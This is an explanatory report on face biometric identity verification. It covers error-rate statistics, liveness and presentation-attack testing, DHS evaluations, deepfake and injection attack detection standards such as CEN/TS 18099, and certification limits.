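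The claim holds only if the attempts were independent, and only for the kind of attack tested. If the laboratory used printed photos, the 42 rejections are no evidence of how the system handles masks.

If N independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate p is below 3/N with 95% confidence. This shortcut, called the rule of three, works because the chance of no errors is (1 − p)^N, which for small p falls to 5% when pN is about 3. For 42 trials it gives 7.1%, close to the exact 6.9%.

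The FIDO Alliance uses the rule for matching, which requires much larger numbers. With 245 volunteers there are 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs of different people. If the software confuses none of them, 3/29,890 gives an error rate of almost exactly 1 in 10,000. The alliance requires only 80% confidence, which lowers the 3 to 1.61. If some errors occur, the laboratory uses bootstrapping. It randomly resamples its own data at least 1,000 times, recalculates the rate each time, and checks how much the results vary. In the alliance's simulation with 298,900 comparisons, a product could make up to 23 errors and still pass.

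Its certification for remote identity verification uses fewer people. Level 1 needs 25 volunteers, who form 300 pairs, and Level 2 needs 100, who form 4,950 pairs. With these samples, the laboratory can confirm only that the error rate is below 1 in 100 at Level 1 and 1 in 3,000 at Level 2. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is based on the vendor's test data. The certificate therefore doesn't give buyers independent evidence that a product meets the FMR limit for proofing.

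The attack test is statistically weaker still. For matching errors, the alliance requires the upper end of the confidence interval to meet the limit, but for IAPAR it requires only the measured rate to do so. A product that accepts 10 of 150 fakes has a measured rate of 6.7%, but its true rate could be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence. A product whose true rate is exactly 7% has about an even chance of passing on any one species. The alliance expects vendors to aim well below its limits to avoid failing by chance, and many may do so, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

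Even the 11% figure holds only if the 150 trials are independent. The laboratory has 15 fakes per species and shows each one ten times. If each fake either always works or never works, its ten showings amount to one trial, and rejecting all 150 supports only a failure rate below 18%. Most products probably fall between full independence and this extreme, but nobody can tell where without the results for each fake.

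### Ten tries

A thief with a suitable fake of the owner's face tries to log in to a system that sits exactly at the 7% limit. With a liveness check, the system allows ten failed attempts in a row before it slows the thief down. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is accepted is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%.

If the thief presents their own face instead, an FMR of 1 in 10,000 gives them a chance of 1 − 0.9999^10, or about 0.1%, of getting in within ten tries. The same product, with the same attempt limit, is roughly 500 times more likely to let in a thief with a fake. Someone who assumes that the "1 in 10,000" in a brochure covers fakes would underestimate the risk by that factor.

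An attacker can keep trying after ten failures, but the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt and disable the biometric after 100 failures. The 90 slower attempts take at least 45 minutes, which is no great obstacle to someone with a stolen phone. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one acceptance is 99.9% with the fake and about 1% without it. Agencies may set lower limits, and these figures are a good reason to do so.

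The thief also needs the physical authenticator that NIST requires alongside any biometric at login. The 52% chance of success in ten attempts applies to someone who already holds it, so it measures how much protection the face check adds after a theft. A remote attacker who has only a video of the owner can't make any of those attempts. NIST also recommends comparing faces on the user's device, because a central service creates more potential for large-scale attacks.

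An impostor at enrolment doesn't need to steal an authenticator, but does have to get past the document and ownership checks as well as the biometric one. The rules for biometrics in identity proofing set no limit on attempts. The FIDO Alliance requires products in its identity verification programme to stop after five transactions, which at an IAPAR of 7% gives an impostor a 30% chance of passing the biometric check at least once.

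A cap on attempts per applicant does little against an impostor with many victims. One who holds evidence for 1,000 people and makes one attempt for each would expect 70 acceptances at the selfie step. NIST recommends but doesn't require velocity checks, which look for signs of this in the frequency and pattern of transactions.

### Where the sums fail

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that attempts are independent. An IAPAR of 7% can mean that every fake works 7% of the time, or that 7% of the fakes work every time and the rest never do. Ten tries with one fake give the 52% above in the first case but only 7% in the second, because a fake that fails once will keep failing. An attacker who makes ten different fakes has a 52% chance in the second case too. The published rate is the same in both cases, so the right figure for a given product depends on how its errors cluster.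 The calculations are more useful for comparing a fake with a zero-effort impostor than for predicting an attacker's chances.

Attackers also learn from their results, dropping fakes that fail and repeating those that succeed, whereas a laboratory presents each fake ten times regardless. FaceTec argued in *NIST 800-63-4.2pd*, its comment on the 2024 draft, that this made the proposed limit of 0.15 "effectively meaningless", since the share of successful attacks would climb once somebody found a method that worked. FaceTec sells liveness checks and gains from stricter rules, but its argument is sound and also applies to a limit of 0.07. Its proposed limit of 0.0 is harder to defend, because no test can establish a rate of zero. Even 150 independent rejections in 150 attempts support only the claim that the rate is below 2%. In practice, a zero limit would require only that the laboratory saw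 no acceptances, however few attempts it made, which would favour tests with fewer attempts.

The measured rate also depends on the tester's skill. According to ISO/IEC, another tester may get a higher or lower APCER from the same species, and training can raise it. Two competent laboratories may therefore not reproduce each other's numbers. A better forger can greatly change the result of an attack test, while adding volunteers to a matching test barely changes its result. The standard therefore advises security evaluators to assume that the attacker always uses the best possible quality, and then to rate the attack potential needed to achieve it.

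The hardest problem is estimating the failure rate for species that nobody tested. For fingerprints alone, the standard estimates that known materials, mixtures and methods would make tens of thousands of species. A proper statistical study would need hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its error rates still wouldn't apply to the next set of materials. For faces, the FIDO Alliance already counts fakes from each make and model of printer as a separate species. By that logic, each new video generator creates a new species, whose failure rate is unknown until somebody measures it. A 7% result from last year's generators would then apply only to those generators. Products may well detect some fakes from new generators, since generators can share flaws, but the confidence calculation doesn't support that assumption.

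### What genuine users pay

A provider can lower its IAPAR by raising the liveness threshold, but the check then rejects more genuine users as well as more fakes. A check that rejected everyone would have an IAPAR of zero. An attack rate therefore means little without the BPCER at the same threshold. The proofing rules on biometrics limit the FNMR but not the BPCER, so a provider could meet the 0.07 requirement while rejecting many honest applicants. The FIDO Alliance guards against this by fixing the threshold during testing and by limiting false rejections to below 7% at its first level.

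Ngan and colleagues report two error rates: the share of fakes an algorithm misses when it is allowed to reject 1% of genuine images, and the share of genuine images it rejects when it is allowed to miss 1% of fakes. They consider the first suitable where fraud is rare or causes little loss, as at automated border gates, and the second where fraud causes large losses, as with access to bank accounts.

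The better threshold also depends on the base rate, the share of applicants who are attackers. Suppose a provider with 100,000 applicants can choose between a lenient threshold, which rejects 1% of genuine users and misses 7% of fakes, and a strict one, which rejects 7% of genuine users and misses 1% of fakes. These error rates are illustrative, but the best algorithms in the 2023 test came close to them on one attack type.

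| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 applicant in 1,000 is an attacker | 7 fakes pass, 999 genuine users rejected | 1 fake passes, 6,993 genuine users rejected |
| 1 applicant in 10 is an attacker | 700 fakes pass, 900 genuine users rejected | 100 fakes pass, 6,300 genuine users rejected |

When attackers are rare, the strict threshold stops six more fakes and turns away 5,994 more genuine people, about 1,000 for each extra fake stopped. When attackers are common, it turns away nine more genuine people for each extra fake stopped. If AI made attacks cheap enough to move a service from the first row towards the second, the strict threshold could become worthwhile even though the check itself had not changed.

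Base rates also affect how likely a rejected person is to be an attacker. In the first row, with the lenient threshold, the check rejects 93 attackers and 999 genuine users, so more than nine in ten of the people it rejects are genuine. In the second row, about 9% are, although the error rates are identical. A provider that treated every rejection as fraud would be wrong about most of the people rejected in the first row.

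For some attacks, catching the fakes means rejecting many more genuine images. For one attack type in the test by Ngan and colleagues, the best algorithm had to reject 20% of genuine images to keep missed fakes at 1%. The matcher also rejects some genuine applicants. If its FNMR is at the limit of 1 in 100 and a strict liveness check has a BPCER of 7%, about 8% of genuine applicants are rejected on a single try. Many of them will succeed on another try if the cause was temporary, such as glare. But genuine attempts aren't independent either. Someone whose phone has a poor camera may fail every time, and a cap on attempts, meant to stop impostors, will shut that person out too.

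## Liveness checks at the camera

When the woman in the benefits example takes her selfie, the liveness check has to determine whether the camera recorded a living face or a copy of one. A passive check analyses the captured picture and requires nothing more from her. An active check requires her to do something in real time, such as blink or turn her head. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), who run liveness tests for the US government, use these definitions in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. Some active checks require no movement. Instead, the phone changes the colour of its screen and the software looks for the effect on the face, a design covered in *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022).

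### The cues behind each check

Passive checks look for traces of a fake, which come from two sources. One is the object in front of the lens. Paper has a texture, a screen has glare and a pixel grid, and a mask doesn't reflect light the way skin does. A better picture doesn't remove these traces, because even a flawless deepfake played on a tablet appears on a screen.

The other cues come from how the fake is made. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) describe detectors that search each frame for blending seams and unnatural textures, and others that look for the biological signals of a living face. Generative models weaken this kind of cue most. A detector learns the flaws of the generators in its training data, and its accuracy can drop when a new tool leaves different or fewer flaws.

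Active checks originally relied on the fact that a photograph or recording cannot respond to an instruction that nobody knew in advance. They still stop prerecorded video, but not a live face swap, in which software replaces the face of a person at the camera as that person moves. When the person turns left as instructed, the false face turns too.

*Seeing is living?* (Li and colleagues, 2022), a study known as LiveBugger, assessed commercial liveness services. Firc and colleagues cite it as a demonstration that checking motion alone is not enough. The services have had four years to change, so the study is a poor guide to products on sale today, but any check that tests only whether the movement happened still has the same weakness.

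Newer designs instead use the prompt to provoke visible errors in a face swap. They ask the user to turn their head far to one side or hold a hand in front of their face, which is hard for face-swapping software to render, and a passive detector then looks for the errors. An active check of this type depends on the same traces of generation as a passive one and has the same problem with new tools.

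### The 2024 demonstration

The most detailed public tests of liveness products come from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs them at the Maryland Test Facility. Its 2024 Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration tested 6 active and 15 passive systems with 661 volunteers. People used the active systems live, while the passive systems analyzed images collected earlier. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, DHS wanted every system to reject fewer than 3% of genuine users and miss fewer than 3% of attacks. Active systems also had to finish in under 30 seconds and satisfy more than 90% of users.

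Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. No active system met the 3% limit on rejecting genuine users, and their rejection rates ran from 3.5% to 58.6%. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the median active system passed 85% of genuine users. Active systems failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. Active checks give instructions, so they also test how well people follow them on a phone. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the limit, and the median passive system made no errors on genuine users.

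One system missed 88% of the printouts and screen replays, the simplest attacks in the test, although the median miss rate was 2%. The six active systems were each scored on two phone platforms, giving 12 combinations. Ten met the benchmark against the simplest class of attack, and six met it against the two harder classes.

The perfect scores may rest on too few attacks to show that the systems meet the 3% benchmark. The testers performed a little over 1,200 attacks. If these had been divided equally among the active systems alone, each system would have faced about 200, or 67 in each of the three classes. By the rule of three, 67 rejections in a row show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate for attacks in that class is below about 4.5%.

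### The 2025 rally

DHS followed the demonstration with the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025, and the results came out in early 2026. Its liveness track covered 6 active and 12 passive systems and 645 volunteers. Paravision (2026), a vendor that took part, describes three classes of attack:

| Class | Effort | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Low | Printouts, replays on a screen |
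| B | Moderate | Masks, cutout photos |
| C | High | Specialised hardware, costlier fakes |

For each measure, DHS set a threshold for acceptable performance and a stricter goal. The threshold for rejecting genuine users was 5%, up from 3% the year before. The goal for missed attacks must have been below 1.7%, because a system with that rate met only the threshold.

DHS published the results under aliases, and some vendors have since said which system was theirs. These three did best:

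| System | Genuine users rejected | Attacks missed | Average time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identy.io, active | 6% | 0% | 18.1 seconds | Missed the 5% threshold for genuine users |
| Idemia, active | 4.8% | 3.3% | 23 seconds | Met every threshold |
| Paravision, passive | Under 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3 seconds | Met every threshold |

The rest of the field was much weaker at stopping attacks. Biometric Update reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the threshold for rejections of genuine users, but only Paravision's met the threshold for missed attacks. Of the six active systems, three met the threshold for missed attacks and two met the one for rejections, but only Idemia's met both.

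According to Incode, another participant, DHS publishes each system's attack rate for the type of attack it handled worst within its worst class, which is harsher than an average. Two systems with the same rate may therefore have failed against quite different fakes.

For example, Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's active system blocked every attack in classes A and B, while its passive system blocked every attack in class C. The classes rank attacks by what they cost the attacker. Neither system met every threshold, so the passive one must have let through some of the cheaper fakes even though it stopped all the expensive ones. A costly fake isn't always harder to detect, so a buyer can't assume that a product that stops hardware-based attacks will also stop a printout.

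Identy.io's release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), reports that the product rejected 3.4% of genuine users on Android phones, well within the limit, but exceeded the limit by one percentage point on iPhones. The release also calls the product "entirely passive" because it asks for no gestures, although it competed in the active track. That track tested the whole process of capturing a face, with real users in front of the vendor's own software, while the passive track tested software that received finished pictures. The track labels therefore reflect who controlled the camera more than whether users had to make gestures.

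NIST's 7% limit for remote proofing applies to the whole system, including the face matcher. A system that misses 1.7% of every type of fake is well under the limit for those fakes. Paravision says the next-best passive system missed eight times as many, or nearly 14%. That system would meet NIST's limit only if the matcher rejected about half of the fakes that passed the liveness check, and the other ten passive systems would need the matcher to reject an even larger share. A matcher does little to stop a good printed photo of the victim, because the photo looks like the victim.

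The vendors' accounts of the rally are also a selected sample, because companies with poor results had no reason to reveal their aliases, and most have not.

### Stored pictures and dark rooms

Paravision's chief product officer, Joey Pritikin, concluded from the rally that passive checks are no longer the weaker option. The results support that for Paravision's own product. The claim is weaker for passive checks in general, because 11 of the 12 missed the attack threshold and the passive systems had an easier test on genuine users, who didn't have to operate them.

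Howard and colleagues measured how much the second problem matters. They tested nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject about 1% of genuine users, on photographs of 634 volunteers taken with three phone models. Some pictures were taken in office lighting with a staff member guiding the volunteer, and others with the same guidance in near darkness. In a third condition, volunteers followed on-screen instructions without staff help while an app took the picture automatically, which is closest to what the woman does at home.

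On the phone where each system performed worst, seven of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users in office light. Only four stayed below 3% with automatic capture, and only one did in low light. One product rejected no genuine users in office light but rejected 66% of those using one phone model in the dark. The researchers estimate from the whole data set that a typical system with a 1.4% rejection rate in office light would reject 2.8% of genuine users with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

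They presented no fakes, so the study doesn't show how many attacks the same systems would miss in the dark, but it does suggest why systems might miss more attacks in the field than in the laboratory. Nearly everyone who enrols is genuine, so a provider whose check turns away one person in 20 will get complaints. Howard and colleagues warn that providers may respond by loosening the threshold, which lets more fakes through in good light as well as bad. The threshold matters in tests too. Paravision missed 3.3% of attacks in the 2024 demonstration, just over the benchmark, and Pritikin said afterwards that the threshold it had recommended may have favoured usability too much, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision builds on RIVTD success with Liveness 2.0 release*.

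### Live face swaps against random gestures

None of the DHS attack classes, as the vendors describe them, includes a face that moves on command. Firc and colleagues, at Brno University of Technology, tested that case in 2026. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions. They appeared as themselves in 36, and in the other 72 one of two publicly available programs swapped their face for someone else's in real time. The swapped video replaced the camera's picture, so this was an injection attack, but the study is still useful here because it used the same prompts as active checks at the camera.

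Each session began with two seconds of holding still, followed by five to nine requests in random order. The requests were to change the pose of the head, make an expression, cover part of the face, or do two things at once. A passive detector that had not been trained on the output of either program scored the video. The researchers measured how well its scores separated fakes from genuine sessions using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine recording. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

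While people held still, the AUC was 0.878. Averaged over the gestures, it rose to 0.988, with a 95% interval for the improvement of 0.032 to 0.161. The AUC stayed between 0.983 and 0.998 when any one of the six volunteers was left out.

The individual kinds of gesture look much less impressive. In this table, the brackets hold the 95% interval for the change from holding still.

| Request | First program | Second program |
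| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Expression | 0.871 (−0.079 to +0.097) | 0.924 (−0.054 to +0.094) |
| Head pose | 0.927 (−0.013 to +0.166) | 0.943 (−0.036 to +0.083) |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 (−0.051 to +0.085) | 0.840 (−0.180 to −0.017) |
| Two things at once | 0.932 (−0.002 to +0.185) | 0.867 (−0.142 to +0.024) |

Seven of the eight intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect from those gestures. The evidence is strongest for head poses, which scored higher against both programs. The one interval that excludes zero is for covering part of the face, which made the second program's fakes harder to spot than holding still did. Even that could be luck, since eight independent comparisons with no real effects would have about a 34% chance of producing at least one 95% interval that excludes zero.

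A plausible explanation is that the second program has a function for coping with objects in front of the face, but the researchers couldn't confirm this because they had no comparison without that function. Earlier work reported that such challenges were effective against 2022-era face swaps. If the explanation is right, a prompt that worked then can become useless or worse when the software improves. A provider that chose its gestures a few years ago has good reason to test them again.

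The large overall gain may also come from averaging. The score for holding still comes from one two-second window, while the score for the gestures is an average over at least five windows, which reduces noise whatever people are doing. The study has no sessions in which volunteers held still for as long as the gestures took, so it can't separate the benefit of moving from the benefit of more footage. The weak results for single gestures make averaging a serious possibility, though a provider that only wants better detection gets it either way.

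Genuine users also responded faster, taking a median of 3.1 seconds to satisfy a request, compared with 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for the two programs. Response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session, which is far too low to base a decision on but possibly useful alongside other evidence. Much of the delay may be processing time, which faster hardware would shorten. The researchers also dropped sessions that timed out and kept no count of them, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

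When the researchers ran their full system, with its own thresholds, it missed 2 of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). If every session is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the rejection rate is about 3% to 26%. The sessions came from only six people, all from one broad ethnic group, so the real uncertainty is greater. The sample is too small to establish an error rate for a product or to rank gestures, but it can show that a detector performs better against two current tools when it uses several prompts, and it gives a reason to doubt that every prompt helps.

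### What a pass is evidence of

The rally's published attack classes are physical: paper, screens, masks and hardware. A screen replay could show a generated face, but the vendors' descriptions don't indicate that the testers used any. DHS has since added deepfake detection to the second round, RIVR-2, as Singal (2026) reports in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*.

The FIDO Alliance acted earlier, adding deepfake video shown to a real camera to Levels A and B in August 2023. Its certification for remote identity verification, which followed in 2024, therefore covered deepfakes from the start. A buyer should still ask which deepfakes were among the 14 attack types in a product's test and when the laboratory made them, since a fake that took Level B effort in 2023 may now take only Level A effort.

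How far a result on physical fakes carries over to AI-made ones depends on the cue the check uses. If a passive check works by recognising screens, it should treat a deepfake on a tablet much like a replay of real footage, so a good class A score is evidence about both. If an active check stops replays because they can't respond to its prompts, its class A score is no evidence about a live face swap, which can respond. A check that looks for flaws in generated images needs a test with current generators, and neither the 2024 demonstration nor the 2025 rally reported one.

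Vendors usually advertise a pass from iBeta, a commercial laboratory that tests products at three levels it defined itself. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* explains that iBeta publishes only that a product passed. To pass, a product must stop every attack, but iBeta often allows it to reject up to 15% of genuine users. Paravision scored 0% on both errors at iBeta's second level, but missed 3.3% of attacks in the first DHS evaluation and 1.7% in the second.

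Incode's results are further apart. In the rally, it had the second-lowest attack rate of the passive systems, nearly 14% by Paravision's comparison. Within about three months, it passed iBeta's third and hardest level with no errors of either kind. Incode credits retraining, but iBeta's fakes may also not have included the type that had beaten the product in Maryland. The published results are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Vendors update these models continually, so even a detailed result applies only to one version, at one threshold, on the phones the laboratory used.

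## Detecting forged video that never passed through a camera

The DHS testers showed their fakes to working cameras. An injected fake bypasses the camera. A good liveness check can work correctly and still miss it, because the check examines what the picture shows, not where it came from.

An injected video has no paper texture or screen glare to detect. A check can still look for flaws that a generator left in the face, but a genuine recording of the victim has none. *What is CEN/TS 18099?* (Zhu, 2026), a guide from the identity verification company Persona, notes that stolen footage can legitimately pass image analysis. The footage does show a real person, but that person isn't the applicant. Requiring the applicant to respond to an unpredictable prompt stops a recording, though not a live face swap.

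Injection attack detection (IAD) automatically detects forged media that did not come from a real sensor. It overlaps with deepfake detection, but an attacker can also inject stolen footage that is not a deepfake.

Injection also suits attackers who work in bulk, because holding masks up to a camera is slower. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports a warning from experts at the European Association for Biometrics that an attacker who can inject data into a system once can repeat the attack at volume.

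Liveness scores offer little evidence that a product can detect injected video. ISO/IEC's standard for liveness tests covers only what someone presents to the sensor, as ISO/IEC acknowledge in their draft on injection. NIST's 7% limit relies on that standard, so a product can meet the limit without being tested on injected video.

### What NIST requires

Section 3.14 of NIST's proofing volume covers injection and forged media in remote processes that use a camera, including video calls with an employee.

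| Providers must | Providers should |
| --- | --- |
| Use technical controls that raise confidence that a genuine sensor produced the media | Authenticate the sensor, or use device attestation |
| Analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery | Look for traces of known generative AI tools, and add human review |
| Test automated analysis on available fakes and genuine media, and record which fakes they used and how many it missed | Detect forged media passively in every capture scenario |
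| Exchange data only over authenticated, protected channels | |

NIST's examples of the first duty are detecting virtual cameras (software that other programs treat as a camera), emulators (software that imitates a phone) and jailbroken phones (phones with the manufacturer's restrictions removed). NIST does not define how much confidence is enough, and it sets no maximum error rate for detecting injection. It requires periodic independent tests of biometric attack detection but prescribes a test standard only for presentation attacks. Section 3.14 would not disqualify a provider whose analysis missed half of the fakes in its own test, as long as the provider recorded the figure.

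The provider has to give its miss rate to a relying party that asks for it. An agency that asks learns which kinds of fake the provider tried and how many got through, which is more than it would learn from a laboratory pass alone. But the provider tests against whatever fakes are "available", so a low miss rate may only mean that its collection is old.

The protected channel stops an outsider from altering the woman's selfie on its way to the provider. It doesn't stop an applicant from submitting forged video, because the applicant can insert the forgery on their own device before the video is encrypted.

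For video calls, providers must also train staff to notice signs of manipulation, such as delay or inconsistent skin tone, and must give the applicant random cues. NIST suggests asking people to move, or to pass an object between the camera and their face. When Firc and colleagues tested live face swaps, covering part of the face made one program's fakes harder for an automated detector to spot. Their test didn't include human observers, who may notice other things, but its result is a reason to test whether the cues work.

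NIST acknowledges that liveness checks and live document capture do not cover every case. Sensor authentication and device attestation (signed evidence from a device about what it is and what state it is in) address the source of the video most directly, but NIST only recommends them.

### A European test for injection

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published the first dedicated specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), in November 2024. The specification separates the attack method (how forged media gets into the system) from the attack instrument (the forged media itself). An attacker could use one method to deliver either a deepfake or a stolen recording, or deliver the same deepfake by a different method.

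The specification has three levels. Zhu gives the number of instruments and methods for each, and the ISO/IEC draft, which builds on the European text, has the same numbers and adds the time allowed:

| Level | Attack instruments | Attack methods | Working time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, basic | None | None | Self-assessment by the developer, or 2 to 3 person-days at a laboratory |
| 2, substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
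| 3, high | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

At Level 1 of CEN/TS 18099, the developer may state that the product meets a set of minimum technical requirements, and nobody has to test it by attacking it. A vendor that advertises conformity with the standard without naming a level could mean only Level 1.

Under the ISO/IEC draft, the evaluator starts from the security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should resist and its defences. The developer can write this document, but the evaluator must confirm that it covers all existing threats, and must also use some instruments and methods that the document does not list. The evaluator first looks for a way to feed video into the product without using the camera. If no method works in the time allowed, the laboratory does not need to make the forged video.

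An attack counts as a vulnerability once it has succeeded and the evaluator has reproduced it at least once. The product then fails if the attack's difficulty score is at or below the level under test, regardless of any error rate. In the FIDO Alliance's liveness test, a product can accept 10 of 150 fakes of one species and still pass. The injection test is stricter about any single weakness, but it doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed. The draft defines error rates only for genuine users, so a provider still needs its own tests to produce the miss rates that NIST requires it to record.

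A product may pass its evaluation even if a harder attack fools it. In the draft's example, a product evaluated at the substantial level is fooled by a high-rated attack but still passes, and the evaluator treats the weakness as residual risk. The laboratory gives the report to the developer, who can keep it private, so a buyer may learn that the product passed but not that an attack succeeded.

The time limits can also cause laboratories to miss attacks. Suppose an expert needs 30 working days to develop an attack with ordinary equipment and public information, and a layperson can then repeat it within a day. This attack scores 18 on the draft's scale, which is only basic, and a Level 2 product should resist it. But a Level 2 evaluation allows 25 person-days in total, including the security target and the report, so the laboratory is unlikely to find the attack unless somebody has already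 published it.

To pass, a product must also accept genuine users about as often as its security target states. The draft requires a test with at least 300 legitimate transactions and recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them. DHS set its threshold at 5% in the 2025 rally, so a product could pass the injection test with a rejection rate three times as high.

Neither document covers the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms, such as secure elements (chips that store keys). A laboratory can report that a product blocked its test attacks, but it needs another standard to assess the cryptography behind an attestation.

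### Editions, drafts and legal duties

CEN initially approved the specification for three years. Its members are due to comment after two years, in late 2026, on whether to turn it into a full European standard. An edition with a later date is not necessarily a revision. The Swedish Institute for Standards approved an edition in February 2026, but it has the same scope and is labelled edition 1, so it appears to be Sweden's adoption of the existing text and not a harder test.

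The international version is still unfinished. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* explains that ISO formed a joint group of biometrics and information security specialists because injection involves both fields. The group circulated its first draft of ISO/IEC 25456 in April 2025, and ISO/IEC still listed it as a working draft in June 2026. One idea under discussion, according to Biometric Update, is a minimum list of attack methods that every country would recognise. Laboratories currently choose their own methods, so a shared list would make their results easier to compare. ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* is a separate project on how to test deepfake detection and report the results.

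In Europe, companies increasingly need to pass an injection test to do some kinds of business. Version 2.1.1 of TS 119 461, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute's specification for identity proofing, requires any remote process that films a physical identity document to protect against injected video, whether prerecorded or generated (ETSI, 2025). For documents, ETSI mentions CEN/TS 18099 only as a possible basis for meeting this requirement. For biometrics, it requires independent testing of injection detection under CEN/TS 18099, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reports that providers need certification at the high level to meet Extended, the stricter of ETSI's two proofing levels, and that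 issuers need the Extended level to put credentials into the EU's planned digital identity wallets.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes ETSI's specification the reference standard from 19 August 2027 for companies that check identities before issuing qualified certificates, which people use for legally recognised electronic signatures, or qualified attestations of personal attributes. The Commission added a requirement that an accredited laboratory or a national authority test the protections for filmed documents, including the one against injection, by that date and every two years afterwards. Protections tested in August 2027 might not be tested again until August 2029, by which time attackers may be using generators that did not exist at the time of the first test.

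By June 2024, France's PVID certification scheme for remote identity verification already required penetration tests with injection attacks and had certified five products, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. *Remote identity proofing for EUDI*, from the French and German cybersecurity agencies ANSSI and BSI, calls for both liveness checks and injection detection in any system that captures video. The United States does not require an independent injection test to a named standard.

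ETSI's text may also change. Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461* notes that ETSI is developing a European standard, still under review in July 2026, from that text.

### A certificate and its limits

In February 2026, iProov, a British vendor of face verification, announced that its Dynamic Liveness product had passed an injection evaluation (iProov, 2026). Ingenium Biometric Laboratories, an accredited British laboratory, spent 40 days on the evaluation and planned for at least three attack methods and 15 instruments. It used its own Level 4, which extends CEN's highest level.

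Ingenium could not get any attack method to work, so no deepfake reached the product. This is a good result for the product's defences against the methods the laboratory tried. But a buyer cannot tell from the certificate whether the product would recognise a deepfake if an attacker found another way to deliver one.

When a laboratory tries three attack methods and all of them fail, how much confidence the result justifies depends on how the laboratory chose the methods. If it chose them at random from all possible methods, the result would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 63% of methods work. A competent laboratory picks the methods most likely to succeed, so the failures should count for more, but there is no formula for how much more.

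The product rejected 1.3% of genuine users. If Ingenium ran only the 300 transactions that the ISO/IEC draft requires, it recorded four rejections, and the true rate could plausibly be above 3%. Even so, the rate is far below the 15% ceiling. iProov describes the evidence as published, but readers have to request the laboratory's report from the company. iProov also writes that NIST now makes organisations prove resistance to injected deepfakes, which goes further than NIST's text. NIST requires controls, analysis and a record of errors, but sets no pass mark.

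More certificates are likely to follow, because iBeta, the American laboratory whose liveness passes many vendors advertise, began offering injection tests up to Level 3 in June 2026. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article, the laboratory's David Yambay says iBeta doesn't mind which part of a customer's system stops an attack. A real attacker would also face the whole system, but a pass may depend on all of it, so a company that buys only the vendor's detection component can't assume that the component would pass alone.

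Yambay also expects the scores of some attacks to fall as technology improves, so a product could later fail a test it had passed.

### Evidence about the camera

Software can also detect forged video without analyzing the picture, by checking whether the device behaves as though it has a real camera. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues tested this idea at Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan, in *Virtual camera detection* (2025). Their software sends requests to the camera through the web browser, and a machine learning model predicts whether the responses come from a physical camera. They collected 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks through virtual cameras, and kept a fifth of the data for the final test.

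The team fixed the share of attacks that the model could miss and measured how many genuine users it then rejected:

| Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Only the setting in the first row is usable, and barely. Among 100,000 applicants of whom 100 are attackers, it would stop 90 attackers and reject about 14,600 genuine people. The last row is less informative than it looks because the test set held only about 560 attacks, so a 0.1% miss rate allows no misses. The threshold there therefore depends on the single attack that looked most like a real camera, and another sample might have given a very different rejection rate.

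The mix of devices may also have helped the model. Attacks made up 225 of the 234 Linux sessions but only about 4% of the Android ones. Since cameras respond differently on different platforms, a model could score well partly by recognising the platform. The published error rates pool all platforms, so they can't be used to measure this effect. However, the researchers report that training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results.

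Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend running the check leniently alongside others. If it missed 10% of attacks and a liveness check independently missed 7% of those, only 0.7% would get through. But if the liveness check turned away 5% of genuine users, the two checks together would turn away about 19%. A provider could reduce this harm by responding to a suspicious camera with further checks. NIST recommends offering people who fail automated fraud checks a trusted referee, an employee trained to decide such cases.

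The experiment covered only virtual camera software. Other kinds of injection bypass that software, and the researchers leave those to different defences.

### Evidence from the hand holding the phone

When someone takes a selfie, the phone's motion sensors record them raising the phone, holding it steady and lowering it. Rantahalvari and colleagues, at the Finnish company Candour and the University of Oulu, tested whether these movements could expose an attack. They recorded 375 genuine selfie captures by 30 people and trained detectors only on genuine movement, so that the detectors would flag anything unusual.

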